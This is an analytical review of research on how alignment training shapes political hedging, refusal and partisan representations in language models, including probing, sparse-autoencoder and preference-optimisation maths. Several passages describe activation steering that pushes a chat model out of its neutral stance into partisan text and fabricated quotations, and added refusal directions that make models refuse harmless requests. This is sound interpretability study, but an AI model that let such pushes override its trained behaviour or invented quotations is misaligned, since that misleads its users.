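| Partisan side | Left-leaning and right-leaning text | The topic |
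| Hedging | Prompts that lead to hedged replies and prompts that lead to one-sided ones | The topic, as far as possible |

The comparison for hedging is the hardest to set up because a model computes the same activation at the end of a given prompt every time, even if random sampling then leads to a hedged reply one time and a one-sided reply the next. Researchers therefore have to compare different prompts on the same topic, or read the activations while the model is writing its reply.

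There is good evidence that detecting a sensitive topic doesn't commit a model to one kind of response. *How Alignment Routes* examines four models' answers to questions on politically sensitive subjects in China. In a sample of 128 Chinese-language outputs, Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda 94% of the time, GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers 88% of the time, and Phi-4-mini was evasive 59% of the time. Probes for political sensitivity were between 93.8% and 99.0% accurate in all four models, including DeepSeek-R1, when tested on a category new to the probes. The study doesn't present these as base models, so it can't show when they learned to detect the topics. But if models with nearly the same ability to detect a topic respond so differently, a controversy direction in a base model would be weak evidence that the model tends to hedge.

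Researchers have studied the partisan direction most. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three chat models to write a statement as each of 552 US politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. Political scientists had used voting records to score each politician from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). To predict these scores, the researchers used a separate linear probe for each of the models' attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of these heads. They trained each probe on half of the politicians and tested it on the other half.

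Predictions from the best single head in each model had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.86 with the real scores, and averaging the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. Most of the useful heads were in the middle layers, which is another reason to doubt that GPT-2's last layer was the right layer to examine. Non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones. The averaged Llama probe, which was trained only on politicians, also predicted the political slant of news outlets, with a correlation of 0.80.

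Pretraining is a likely source of the direction, since the web is full of text by and about politicians, but the experiment can't confirm this because Llama 2 Chat, Mistral Instruct and Vicuna are all chat models. Tam's probe is better suited to that question because it reads a partisan direction in both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1.

Kim and colleagues also used their probes to mark the political slant of each token in essays by Mistral. The essay on immigration gives the arguments of supporters "on the one hand" and of opponents "on the other hand". An essay like this could average near zero because its liberal and conservative passages cancel out, but a text with no political content, such as a recipe, could also score near zero. The essay on abortion hedges in the same way at first, but then leans to one side by calling the right to choose "a fundamental human right".

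### Refusal before alignment training

Refusal is easier to study than hedging because it usually starts with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a refusal direction by taking a difference in means. They averaged a chat model's activations over 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

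*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues asked whether safety training creates the refusal direction or whether the base model already has it. They ran harmful and harmless requests through the base and chat versions of four models and measured the cosine similarity between each last-token activation and the chat model's refusal direction. Similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones in the base models, much as in the chat models. They concluded that the representation exists before safety training and is then repurposed for refusal.

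This is probably the best available model for how alignment training might produce hedging. But the two sets of requests differ in harmfulness, so the result shows only that base models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, not that they have a habit of refusing. A model that predicts web text would benefit from distinguishing a bomb-making guide from a cake recipe even if it never refused anything.

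In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models often refuse harmful requests, contrary to what Arditi and colleagues had written. The base models they tested refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both refused only 3% of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, both versions' refusals depended on the refusal direction, and alignment training seemed to reinforce what was already there.

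If hedging followed the same pattern, that would support the strongest version of the amplification account. Lake and colleagues found that relatively few of the Llama 2 base model's answers gave both sides, which suggests that hedging starts out weaker than refusal in these models. But the prompts differed too much for a firm comparison.

### How much the direction changes

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, calculated a separate refusal direction for each stage of training. Their main example was Llama 3.1 8B in its base version, an SFT-only version and Meta's final chat version. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, the SFT version 99% and the final version 98%. This suggests that training on example answers alone is enough to make a model refuse nearly all harmful requests.

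The base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from the two later versions. The researchers also added each direction to the activations for harmless requests to see whether it would cause a refusal.

| Direction added | Model receiving it | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 59% |
| Base | SFT | 85% |
| Base | Final chat | 8% |
| SFT | Final chat | 98% |
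| Final chat | Final chat | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that alignment training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version has limited use afterwards. The 8% in the final chat model fits that conclusion well, but the 85% in the SFT version suggests that some of the base model's mechanism still worked after SFT. The drop from 85% to 8% doesn't show what preference optimization did, because the SFT version came from a different training recipe than Meta's chat model.

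Truthfulness changed much less than refusal. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same in all three versions. A truthfulness probe trained on the base model was also accurate on the final chat model, within four percentage points of a probe trained on the chat model itself on all six test sets. Alignment training can therefore preserve one direction and alter another in the same network. We can't infer from either result what happens to controversy. It seems more like truthfulness, because both describe the text, whereas refusal describes what the model is about to do, so I would be wary of assuming by default that controversy follows the refusal results.

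The findings of Arditi and colleagues and of Du and colleagues can both be right, because the base model could contain the chat model's refusal direction as a small part of a larger difference between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0), and harmful and harmless requests differ by (1, 5) in the base model. The cosine similarity of the two directions is only 1/√26, or about 0.2. Harmful requests still score 1 point higher than harmless ones along the chat model's direction, which is enough to tell them apart if the scores within each group don't vary much. Du and colleagues also chose the most effective layer and token for each direction, so the directions may come from different parts of the network, which could lower their similarity further.

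Even a chat model may have more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are harmful, too vague to answer, or treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Adding any of them made the model refuse more often, by similar amounts, but the style of refusal varied, from citing a policy to asking for missing details or gently deflecting the question. Joad and colleagues studied only chat models, so the variety could come from pretraining or from alignment training.

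### What carries over to hedging

The refusal studies make it plausible that alignment training could teach a model to hedge based on a distinction the base model already makes. They also suggest that this training could strengthen a weak habit partly by changing the mechanism behind it.

The analogy between refusal and hedging has limits. The first few words of a reply often settle whether it is a refusal, so it makes sense to look for refusal in the activation at the end of the prompt. A hedged reply, however, can open with a clear claim and bring in the other side two paragraphs later. The topic is also a poorer guide to when a model should hedge than to when it should refuse. A model should refuse to help with a bombing however the user words the request, but "Should abortion be legal?" and "In what year did the Supreme Court decide *Roe v. Wade*?" share a topic, and only the first gives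 a model reason to hedge.

Hedging may also have several directions. The reply "I'd rather not give a personal view" resembles the refusals that Joad and colleagues collected for requests that treat the model as a person. A survey of arguments for and against is more like an encyclopaedia article, and pretraining data will include many of those. The first could come mostly from alignment training and the second mostly from pretraining, and a study that counted both as hedging would miss the difference.

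### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

A recent base model may have learned its habits from the output of chat models. People have posted large numbers of ChatGPT's replies online since it appeared in November 2022, and developers may also include example instructions and answers in pretraining data.

To check whether chatbot text in the pretraining data could explain refusals in base models, Kissane and colleagues tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT. They report that the results for this model are evidence against the view that alignment training just reinforces an existing mechanism. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 did support that view, but in the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, they acknowledge that much less is known about those models' pretraining data. The clearest evidence for the view therefore comes from models that may have been trained on chatbot text.

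But chatbot transcripts can't explain everything. The same comments describe a test of Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public text collection that predates ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. That rose to 100% when the prompt first described a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The description doesn't mention refusing, so the model must have associated refusal with that kind of character or conversation. Many of the refusals were incompetent, and without the description Pythia often produced nonsense, so its lower rate may reflect its limited ability as well as its cleaner data.

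A similar test for hedging would require few resources. Researchers could ask Pythia contested and uncontested questions, with and without the description of a polite assistant, and count the hedged replies. GPT-2's age would be an advantage here too, although the model may be too weak to give coherent answers.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a way to find topics that a model processes unusually. The method trains a second model to reproduce the first model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts where the two still differ. Out of 518 groups of prompts, the group on politically sensitive topics in China produced the largest difference for Qwen2.5 7B, a Chinese model.

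The model under test is listed in the detailed results as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, and the model trained to imitate it as the base version. One appendix instead introduces Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model as base checkpoints, which would suggest that the political sensitivity existed before alignment training. Haselhorst and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the chat model and its imitator to alignment training. When they ran the same procedure on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 as a control, the China-related prompts didn't stand out. They add that the comparison can't establish whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose. The signal was much weaker for DeepSeek than for Qwen, and both were weaker than the signals from models with deliberately planted behaviours.

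The Qwen result is therefore some evidence that alignment training created the behaviour on one set of political topics, or at least changed it greatly. It doesn't rule out that the base model already distinguished those topics, because the method only detects where the chat model's processing differs from what the imitation learned. The behaviour also seems very different from hedging, judging by the propaganda that Qwen2.5-7B produced in the Chinese-language sample.

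## One model's internals before and after alignment training

*The Neutral Mask*, by Wendy Tam, compares how the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B represent partisanship. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for controversy. Tam concluded that the chat model still distinguishes Republican from Democratic text, but that alignment training stopped this information from influencing what it writes. There is good evidence for the first claim, but the second is doubtful, partly because of an experiment Tam had published earlier.

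According to Tam, Meta aligned Llama 3.1 through several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. In rejection sampling, the model generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the developer uses it as a training example. Meta preferred these methods to reinforcement learning with PPO, which it reported to be less stable and harder to scale. Tam still often uses "RLHF" as shorthand for the whole process. She compares only the first and last models, so her results can't separate the effect of SFT from that of DPO.

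### Scoring 84 prompts

The partisan direction comes from an earlier paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026). Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to predict the author's party from the activations. Probes on the first few layers did little better than chance, but the signal grew stronger through the middle of the network and was stable by layer 14. She chose layer 18, which leaves enough later layers for a change in the activations to affect the output.

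The layer-18 probe has a cross-validated AUC of 0.935, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen Republican tweet above a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. AUC and accuracy measure different things, and many tweets (such as "Happy Festivus") have no partisan content, but the activations seem to contain more information about party than the model's answers do.

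For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam wrote 84 unfinished sentences about contested issues, history, science and everyday matters, such as "The Vietnam War was" and "The best way to cook a steak is". She gave them to both versions of the model and calculated the partisan score, *s* = *h* · *w*, of each layer-18 activation. Republican tweets average 0.080 on this scale and Democratic tweets −0.086.

| Scores on the 84 prompts | Base model | Chat model |
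|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The chat model's scores cover less than a quarter of the base model's range. The base model's highest score is an outlier, from a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Without that prompt, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, so the narrowing doesn't depend on the outlier.

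The completions changed too. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the foundation's voice with a list of its principles, including free enterprise and limited government. The chat model started a new sentence identifying the foundation as a conservative think tank, then listed its positions. For "Medicare for All would", the base model wrote "be a disaster for the American people" and then repeated itself, while the chat model described the proposal neutrally. The chat model's summary on abortion called the topic "complex and sensitive" and set out arguments under separate labels.

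### What the scores can't tell us

Tam warns against concluding from the base scores that the base model has strong partisan leanings, some left-wing and some right-wing, and that alignment training weakened them. The probe learned its direction from the chat model's activations, and the same direction may mean something different in the base model. She notes that the base model's text tends to match the side its scores suggest, but says that only a probe trained on the base model could settle the question.

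Such a probe might well give similar results. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), probes trained on base models transferred to chat models for several kinds of subject, including political figures, much as Du and colleagues' truthfulness probe did. However, both studies transferred probes from base to chat models, while Tam did the reverse.

The probe was trained on finished tweets and probably picks up properties other than partisanship when it reads unfinished sentences. The chat model's average score of 0.169 is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, yet Tam describes its replies as neutral on all 84 prompts. In the base model, the Heritage Foundation prompt scored about 12 standard deviations above the Republican tweets' average, which is implausible as a measure of how Republican those four words are.

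The format of the prompts may explain some of the narrowing. Software that runs a chat model normally wraps the user's message in a template, which ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Tam doesn't say whether she used a template or which token she scored. If she used one and scored the last token, all 84 of the chat model's scores came from the same marker, while the base model's came from words like "be", "was" and "promotes". The marker's activation still reflects the prompt before it, but the scores would probably be closer together even if alignment training hadn't changed how the model represents partisanship.

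The replies suggest that she used a template. "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform" is how an assistant answers a message, whereas a model only continuing the text would carry on from "would". It would be useful to score both models without the template, and to test whether the chat model's activations also bunch together along directions unrelated to politics. If they do, the narrowing isn't specific to partisanship.

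### Splitting activations into features

A partisan score combines everything in the activation that points toward one party or the other. To separate these components, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few reusable parts, called features. A tweet that attacks the president's border policy in a numbered list might activate one feature for immigration, another for attacks on the president and a third for numbered lists.

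The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation of 4,096 numbers into 32,768 feature strengths and sets all but the 64 largest to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from those 64. Each feature has its own direction *d*, and the decoder multiplies it by the feature's strength *a*:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*₆₄*d*₆₄

Here *b* is a constant that the decoder always adds. Training adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt activation as close to the original as possible. The limit of 64 forces the network to find parts that are useful on their own. When Tam tried a looser method that only penalised large feature strengths, an average activation had more than 27,000 active features, and that many are no easier to interpret than the activation itself.

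To find features with political content, Tam ranked all the features by how much they helped predict a tweet's party, then read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the top ones. She identified five, which she calls policy features. One responds to attacks on President Biden and another to progressive advocacy of new laws. The other three respond to Republican opposition rhetoric; crime and inflation; and social justice advocacy on abortion and guns. For each feature, at least 28 of the 30 tweets leaned toward the same party.

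These five features fired on some of the 84 prompts in the base model but on none in the chat model. The number of active features also fell, from 706 to 244. If every prompt activated 64 features, the average active feature fired on about 8 prompts in the base model and about 22 in the chat model. The chat model's activations were therefore much more similar across prompts, which would also happen if the prompts all ended with the same token.

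Tam says she trained the autoencoder on activations from the tweets, but doesn't say which version of the model produced those activations. It was almost certainly the chat version. The five policy features have the same identifying numbers as in *The Amplifying Mirror*, where she used the chat model, and two separate training runs would be very unlikely to number them identically. Some of the 706 features in the base model may therefore reflect a poor fit, since the autoencoder was trained on a different version of the model.

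The autoencoder was built for the chat model, so a poor fit can't explain why the policy features were inactive on the 84 prompts. The chat model does activate these features on partisan tweets, which is how Tam found them. The result therefore shows only that a phrase like "Medicare for All would" doesn't have the same effect on the chat model as a politician's attack on Biden, which is a much weaker finding than that alignment training switched the features off.

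### The formal-register feature

Tam also used the autoencoder to work out why the chat model's neutral replies came with Republican-side scores. About 34 features per prompt pushed the score toward the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 pushed it back by 0.191, leaving a net shift of 0.041. Feature 32143 alone accounts for 79.4% of that net shift.

This feature made the largest contribution on 83 of the 84 prompts, all except the steak prompt. The tweets that activate it most cover subjects as different as fentanyl, Afghanistan and election reform, but they all have numbered items, lettered sub-points, and citations of sources and statistics. Tam concludes that the feature represents a formal style which alignment training encourages, and that it points toward the Republican side only because more of the formal tweets came from Republicans (18 of the 20 she counted). This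 reading is sensible, since a direction trained to separate two parties will reflect any difference between them, including formatting.

Her explanation for the rest of the average is less convincing. She attributes 0.114 of the 0.169 to where congressional tweets fall on the partisan direction, but the average for all the tweets has to lie between the two parties' averages of −0.086 and 0.080, and 0.114 is outside that range. Either the two calculations use different scales or the constant represents something other than the average tweet.

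### The steering test

The evidence so far shows only which features are active. To find out whether they affect the text, Tam added feature directions to the layer-18 activations while each model was writing. She tested two policy features, three features she classed as stylistic, and the whole partisan direction as a control. She ran each one on 12 prompts at strengths of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6, generating one completion per combination, or 360 per model.

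When Tam pushed the base model along the feature's anti-Biden direction, it continued "DEI programs in the federal government are" with "a joke". When pushed along the progressive direction, it called them a moral imperative. In both cases, the chat model described what the programs were designed to do, and its framing changed only slightly. The pushes had little effect on either model's advice on cooking steak.

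The printed examples show less than the striking contrast on the DEI prompt suggests. Without any steering, the base model had already called DEI programs "a good idea" and abortion access a right, so the progressive push made its text more emphatic or more specific without changing its side. The base model changed sides in only one printed example, the anti-Biden push on the DEI prompt. With a single completion per combination, it is also unclear how often the same thing would happen if Tam repeated the test.

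She reports the average change in the partisan score as well:

| Direction added at strength 6 | Tam's description | Change in partisan score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole partisan direction | Control | +12.00 |
| Feature 9036 | Anti-Biden rhetoric | +1.46 |
| Feature 19268 | Progressive advocacy | −1.28 |
| Feature 25717 | Style of posts on energy, taxes and spending | +1.29 |
| Feature 9202 | Institutional voice | −1.16 |
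| Feature 32143 | Formal discourse | +0.44 |

These changes were identical in the two models. Tam takes this as a sign that the chat model's representations still respond to steering and that only the link to the text is missing. But the changes had to be identical. If you add a direction *d* at strength *α* to an activation, the new score is:

(*h* + *αd*) · *w* = *h* · *w* + *α*(*d* · *w*)

The change is *α*(*d* · *w*), which doesn't depend on *h* or on anything else about the model. You would get the same number from a network with random weights. Tam gives this explanation when she presents the table, so it is odd that she later counts the equal shifts as evidence. The only informative result of the steering test is the difference in the text.

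### Whether the connection is really severed

Tam writes that alignment training "severs the causal pathway" from partisan directions to the chat model's output, but she had already changed the same model's stance by pushing along the partisan direction, which should be impossible if the pathway were severed. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, she steered the model at the same layer along the whole direction, with pushes equal to 15–30% of the activation's length. When pushed left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive coverage. When pushed right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the line to a Republican congressman.

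The model didn't always shift in the direction she pushed it. It opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way she pushed, and when she pushed it left on expanding the Supreme Court, it invented a quotation from Barack Obama against the idea. Still, across 150 prompts she found repeated changes in stance, style and cited authorities. The later layers of the chat model can evidently still turn a partisan activation into partisan text.

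Tam cites this result as proof that the model's neutrality is fragile. She thinks a strong enough push gets around the guardrails that alignment training put in place. She may be right, but then "severed" is the wrong word, because a connection that blocks weak signals and carries strong ones still exists.

The chat model may have changed its stance in one experiment and kept it in the other for at least three reasons. One is the choice of direction. A policy feature overlaps only slightly with the whole partisan direction, and at the same strength it moved the score at most about an eighth as far. Tam also steered along the whole direction in *The Neutral Mask* but included none of the resulting text, which would have been the best test of whether the two experiments' results really conflict.

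The two experiments also set the strength of the push differently. The earlier one scaled it to the activation, while the later one used fixed strengths of 3 and 6. Without knowing the activations' magnitudes, we can't say which push was stronger, or whether the fixed push was equally strong relative to the base and chat models' activations.

The third possibility is the prompt format, which I find the most interesting for hedging. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the chat model continued the sentence it was given, often in the style of a news article or a book blurb. In *The Neutral Mask*, it replied as an assistant. Even when Tam removed the partisan component from the activations in the first paper, instead of adding to it, the model still wrote that Medicare for All would "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". In *The Neutral Mask*, the same model wrote a neutral description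 when prompted with the same words and no steering.

If the format is responsible, the chat model's neutrality depends largely on its role as an assistant and weakens when the text looks like an ordinary web page. A researcher could easily test this by giving both models the same prompts with and without the chat template, applying the same pushes each time. The comparison in *The Neutral Mask* may combine two changes, one in the model's weights and one in the way Tam prompted it.

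So the evidence supports a more modest version of her conclusion. The chat model still has information about partisanship, but in ordinary assistant use it seems harder to push into partisan text than the base model. It is still unclear whether alignment training weakened the connection between that information and the model's output, or made the model so likely to begin with a neutral description that small pushes have little effect.

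### Other experiments with political steering

No independent group seems to have repeated Tam's comparison. The closest work steers models along political directions but doesn't compare base and chat versions. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) steers eight open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. It uses separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social issues, because a left-wing position on one can go with a right-wing position on another.

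Hu and colleagues also used the logit lens to track how a steered answer develops inside the model. This method converts the activation at each layer into the words the model would be most likely to produce if that layer were the last. They asked Mistral 7B whether raising taxes on the rich to provide for the poor has a positive or negative social impact. Without steering, the most likely words were positive. Steering the model to the political right made them negative, but in the last two layers "negative" gave way to "subject". They suggest that this begins a reply that calls the question subjective and declines to answer it. In Llama 3 8B, the word "neutral" became more likely when they steered against the political leaning of the statement being discussed.

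This is closer to hedging than anything in Tam's papers. It suggests that a model can form a partisan answer in its middle layers and replace it with a noncommittal one just before the output. But the examples are few, and the logit lens gives only a rough picture of what a middle layer contributes. The override also has limits, because steering made Mistral's longer answers about inherited wealth more critical or more supportive. The experiment didn't include a base model, so we can't tell whether alignment training installed the override. Running the same prompt through the base version of Mistral 7B would be an obvious next step.

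Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and two other models along a liberal-conservative direction. Steering reliably changed how the models judged political bias in other people's statements, but its effects on their votes in simulations were lopsided. Zhang attributes the lopsidedness to alignment training. This is plausible because developers may well have trained models to be careful about voting, but it remains a guess without base models for comparison.

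### What this means for hedging

The most direct evidence on hedging in *The Neutral Mask* is the text of the completions. They match what Lake and colleagues found in Llama 2, where the base model usually took a side and the chat model usually presented both. However, Tam gave the models unfinished sentences instead of questions. "Abortion access in America should be" needs an opinion to complete it, so a base model that supplies one is only finishing the sentence. She also relied on her own reading of the replies, without a graded scale, and some of the replies she calls balanced only describe the topic. For example, explaining what Medicare for All is avoids judging the policy but doesn't present two sides.

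The internal measurements are less informative. The chat model's narrower range of partisan scores is equally consistent with hedging and with sticking to neutral facts. It also does not help determine whether alignment training creates hedging or amplifies it, because the partisan score was not designed to measure controversy.

The steak prompt is useful as more than a control because the chat model hedges on it, though few people would call steak a controversial topic. The chat model says that the best method is "a matter of personal preference" and lists several, while the base model simply recommends searing the steak and finishing it in the oven. Tam counts the two answers as similar because both give practical cooking advice. Something similar happened in *The Amplifying Mirror* when Tam asked the chat model about the best energy source for a home. Whichever way she steered it, the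 model began by saying that the answer depends on several factors.

Some of what looks like political hedging may therefore be a general habit of qualifying answers and listing options. The formal-register feature also suggests this, since it was prominent on nearly every prompt, whatever the topic. The habit can't explain all of the hedging, because the chat model called abortion, but not steak, a sensitive topic. Still, researchers who asked only political questions would mistake the general habit for a response to controversy.

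Tam's autoencoder could help to separate the two. She steered both models along the formal-register feature, but printed only the text from the policy features. If steering the base model along the formal-register feature makes it list arguments on both sides of abortion, then it already associates that style with balance, and alignment training may only have had to make the style more common. Feature 7612 is closer to controversy itself. It fires on heated rhetoric from both parties, with 16 of its 30 strongest tweets from one side and 14 from the other. Tam had little use for it because it doesn't separate the parties, but for a study of hedging, that makes it worth testing on contested and uncontested prompts in both models.

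## What the training objective can amplify and what it can create

Comparing finished models doesn't show what happened during training, but the mathematics of preference optimization can partly explain it. In its standard form, this stage multiplies the probabilities a model already gives to its answers, so it can be described as amplification, though the multiplier can be enormous. The training stage before it follows different rules.

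### The penalty for leaving the reference model

RLHF trains a model to earn high rewards while staying close to a fixed model called the reference, usually a copy of the model as it was when this stage began. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the goal, training looks for the model *π* that maximises:

average reward − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*ref)

For a prompt *x*, *π*(*y* | *x*) is the new model's probability of giving the answer *y*, *π*ref(*y* | *x*) is the reference model's probability of giving it, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the answer's reward. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new model differs from the reference model. It is the average of log(*π*/*π*ref) over the new model's answers. The developer chooses *β*, a positive number that sets how heavily the objective penalizes this difference.

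If the new model gives an answer twice as often as the reference did, it incurs a penalty of *β* × log 2, or about 0.7*β*, each time it gives that answer. If the answer becomes a thousand times as common, the penalty is about 6.9*β* each time. A model can therefore learn to give answers the reference rarely gave, but only if the extra reward makes up for the penalty.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. If one hedged paragraph about abortion scored 0.01 more than any other answer, the ideal model would always repeat it word for word, however rarely the reference model hedged.

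With the penalty, the optimum has an exact formula, which *EXACT* (2026) derives step by step. The probabilities of all the answers to a prompt must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the optimum, no such trade can improve the total. An extra sliver of probability must therefore be worth the same amount, *c*, on every answer:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β*(log(*π*(*y* | *x*)/*π*ref(*y* | *x*)) + 1) = *c*

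Solving for *π* gives:

*π*(*y* | *x*) = *π*ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is the sum of *π*ref × exp(*r*/*β*) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is unique. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula also covers training with verifiable rewards, because only the source of the reward differs.

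### How far a rare habit can rise

Suppose the reference model hedges in 5% of its answers about abortion, and every hedged answer earns 2 points more than every one-sided answer. Under the model of human choice that Rafailov and colleagues use, a 2-point advantage means that raters prefer the hedged answer 88% of the time. Let *β* be 0.5. *Z*(*x*) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when we compare the odds of hedging before and after:

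new odds = old odds × exp(2/0.5) = (5/95) × 54.6 ≈ 2.87

Odds of 2.87 to 1 are a share of 2.87/3.87, or about 74%. If the reference hedges only once in a million answers, the same training raises that to about one in 18,000, which no user would ever notice. These figures depend heavily on *β*:

| Hedged share before training | After, *β* = 1 | After, *β* = 0.5 | After, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
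| 5% | 28% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 5.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 135,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 99.8% |

With a weak enough penalty, preference training can make even a one-in-a-million habit dominant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the limit as the penalty weight *β* approaches zero, where the model gives only the highest-reward answers among those the reference model supports. This restriction excludes very little, because a language model gives nearly every string of words some probability, however small. Although preference training only reweights answers the reference model could already give, most people would say it had created a habit if it raised hedging from one in a million to 99.8%.

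PPO samples answers from the model, scores them and adjusts the weights, so in practice it can reinforce hedging only if some of the sampled answers hedge. If 5% of the model's answers hedge, 20 samples will contain one on average. If one in a million does, even 100,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of containing one.

The formula also shows why a chat model's pattern of hedging is poor evidence of where that pattern came from. Suppose raters like caveats equally on every topic, and the reference hedges on 5% of abortion questions and 0.5% of cooking questions. The same 55-fold increase in odds raises those shares to 74% and 22%, so the chat model hedges more on abortion because the reference did. Now suppose the reference hedges on 1% of questions on both topics, but raters reward hedging only on abortion. The same increase in odds raises the abortion share to 36%, and the cooking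 share stays at 1%. This chat model also hedges more on abortion, but entirely because of the raters.

### Where the formula doesn't apply

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the objective of SFT, which is to make the example answers as probable as possible, with no penalty for moving away from a reference model. The loss for an example is −log *π*(*y* | *x*), which is about 3 for an answer with a probability of 5% and about 14 for one with a probability of one in a million. Training can therefore reduce the loss most on the answers to which the model gives the lowest probability. If 70% of the example answers to a contested question hedge, a model that fits the examples perfectly will hedge 70% of the time, whatever the base model did. In practice, the base model's habits can still matter, because developers stop after a few passes through the data and users ask questions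 that the examples don't cover.

The reference for preference training is normally the SFT model, not the base model, so SFT could have produced the 5% in the worked example. If the base model hedged in 0.1% of its answers and SFT raised that to 5%, SFT would have multiplied the odds by about 53 and preference training by about 55. Anyone who looked only at preference training would call it amplification, even though about half of the total increase in log-odds came from SFT. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT sets most of a model's stances, including neutrality.

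DPO has the same ideal optimum as RLHF, but it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both answers in each comparison from the SFT model. Raters can then reward only the kinds of answer that model already writes. Rafailov and colleagues also say that developers would like to reuse public comparisons, which may include hedged answers by other models. In that case, DPO can raise the probability of hedging even if the model being trained hasn't produced hedged answers itself. SimPO drops the reference model, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

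Running several rounds of training also weakens the limit if the developer uses the result of each round as the reference for the next, because the multipliers compound. With a reward advantage of 2 and *β* at 0.5, a behavior that starts at one in a million reaches 14% after three rounds and 90% after four, provided that training finds the optimum each time. Korbak and colleagues caution that it may not, since the network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution.

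The formula also treats each prompt separately, so if every answer to a question about immigration earns the same reward, the ideal model answers that question exactly as the reference model did. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so rewarding caveats in medical advice could lead to more hedging about immigration. This spillover might explain why OLMo 3 declined more survey questions after its last stage of reinforcement learning, although that stage may also have rewarded caution directly.

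The formula describes how often a model gives each answer, not how the network computes it. Training could raise hedging from 5% to 74% either by strengthening an existing link or by building a new feature that recognises contested questions. The change in Llama 3.1's refusal direction is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lake and colleagues took their results to support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). Under this hypothesis, alignment teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

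To test this, they trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, with no preference optimization. Crowd workers judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as those of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in 58%. Just 13 of the examples showed the assistant partly or fully refusing a harmful request, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

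Choosing one of these formats can also mean choosing what an answer says, so hedging may not be purely a matter of format. Zhou and colleagues took 400 of their examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and automatically discarded answers written in the first person. They wanted the style of a helpful assistant and weren't aiming at politics, but a filter like that removes "I think abortion should be legal" and keeps an impersonal survey of the debate.

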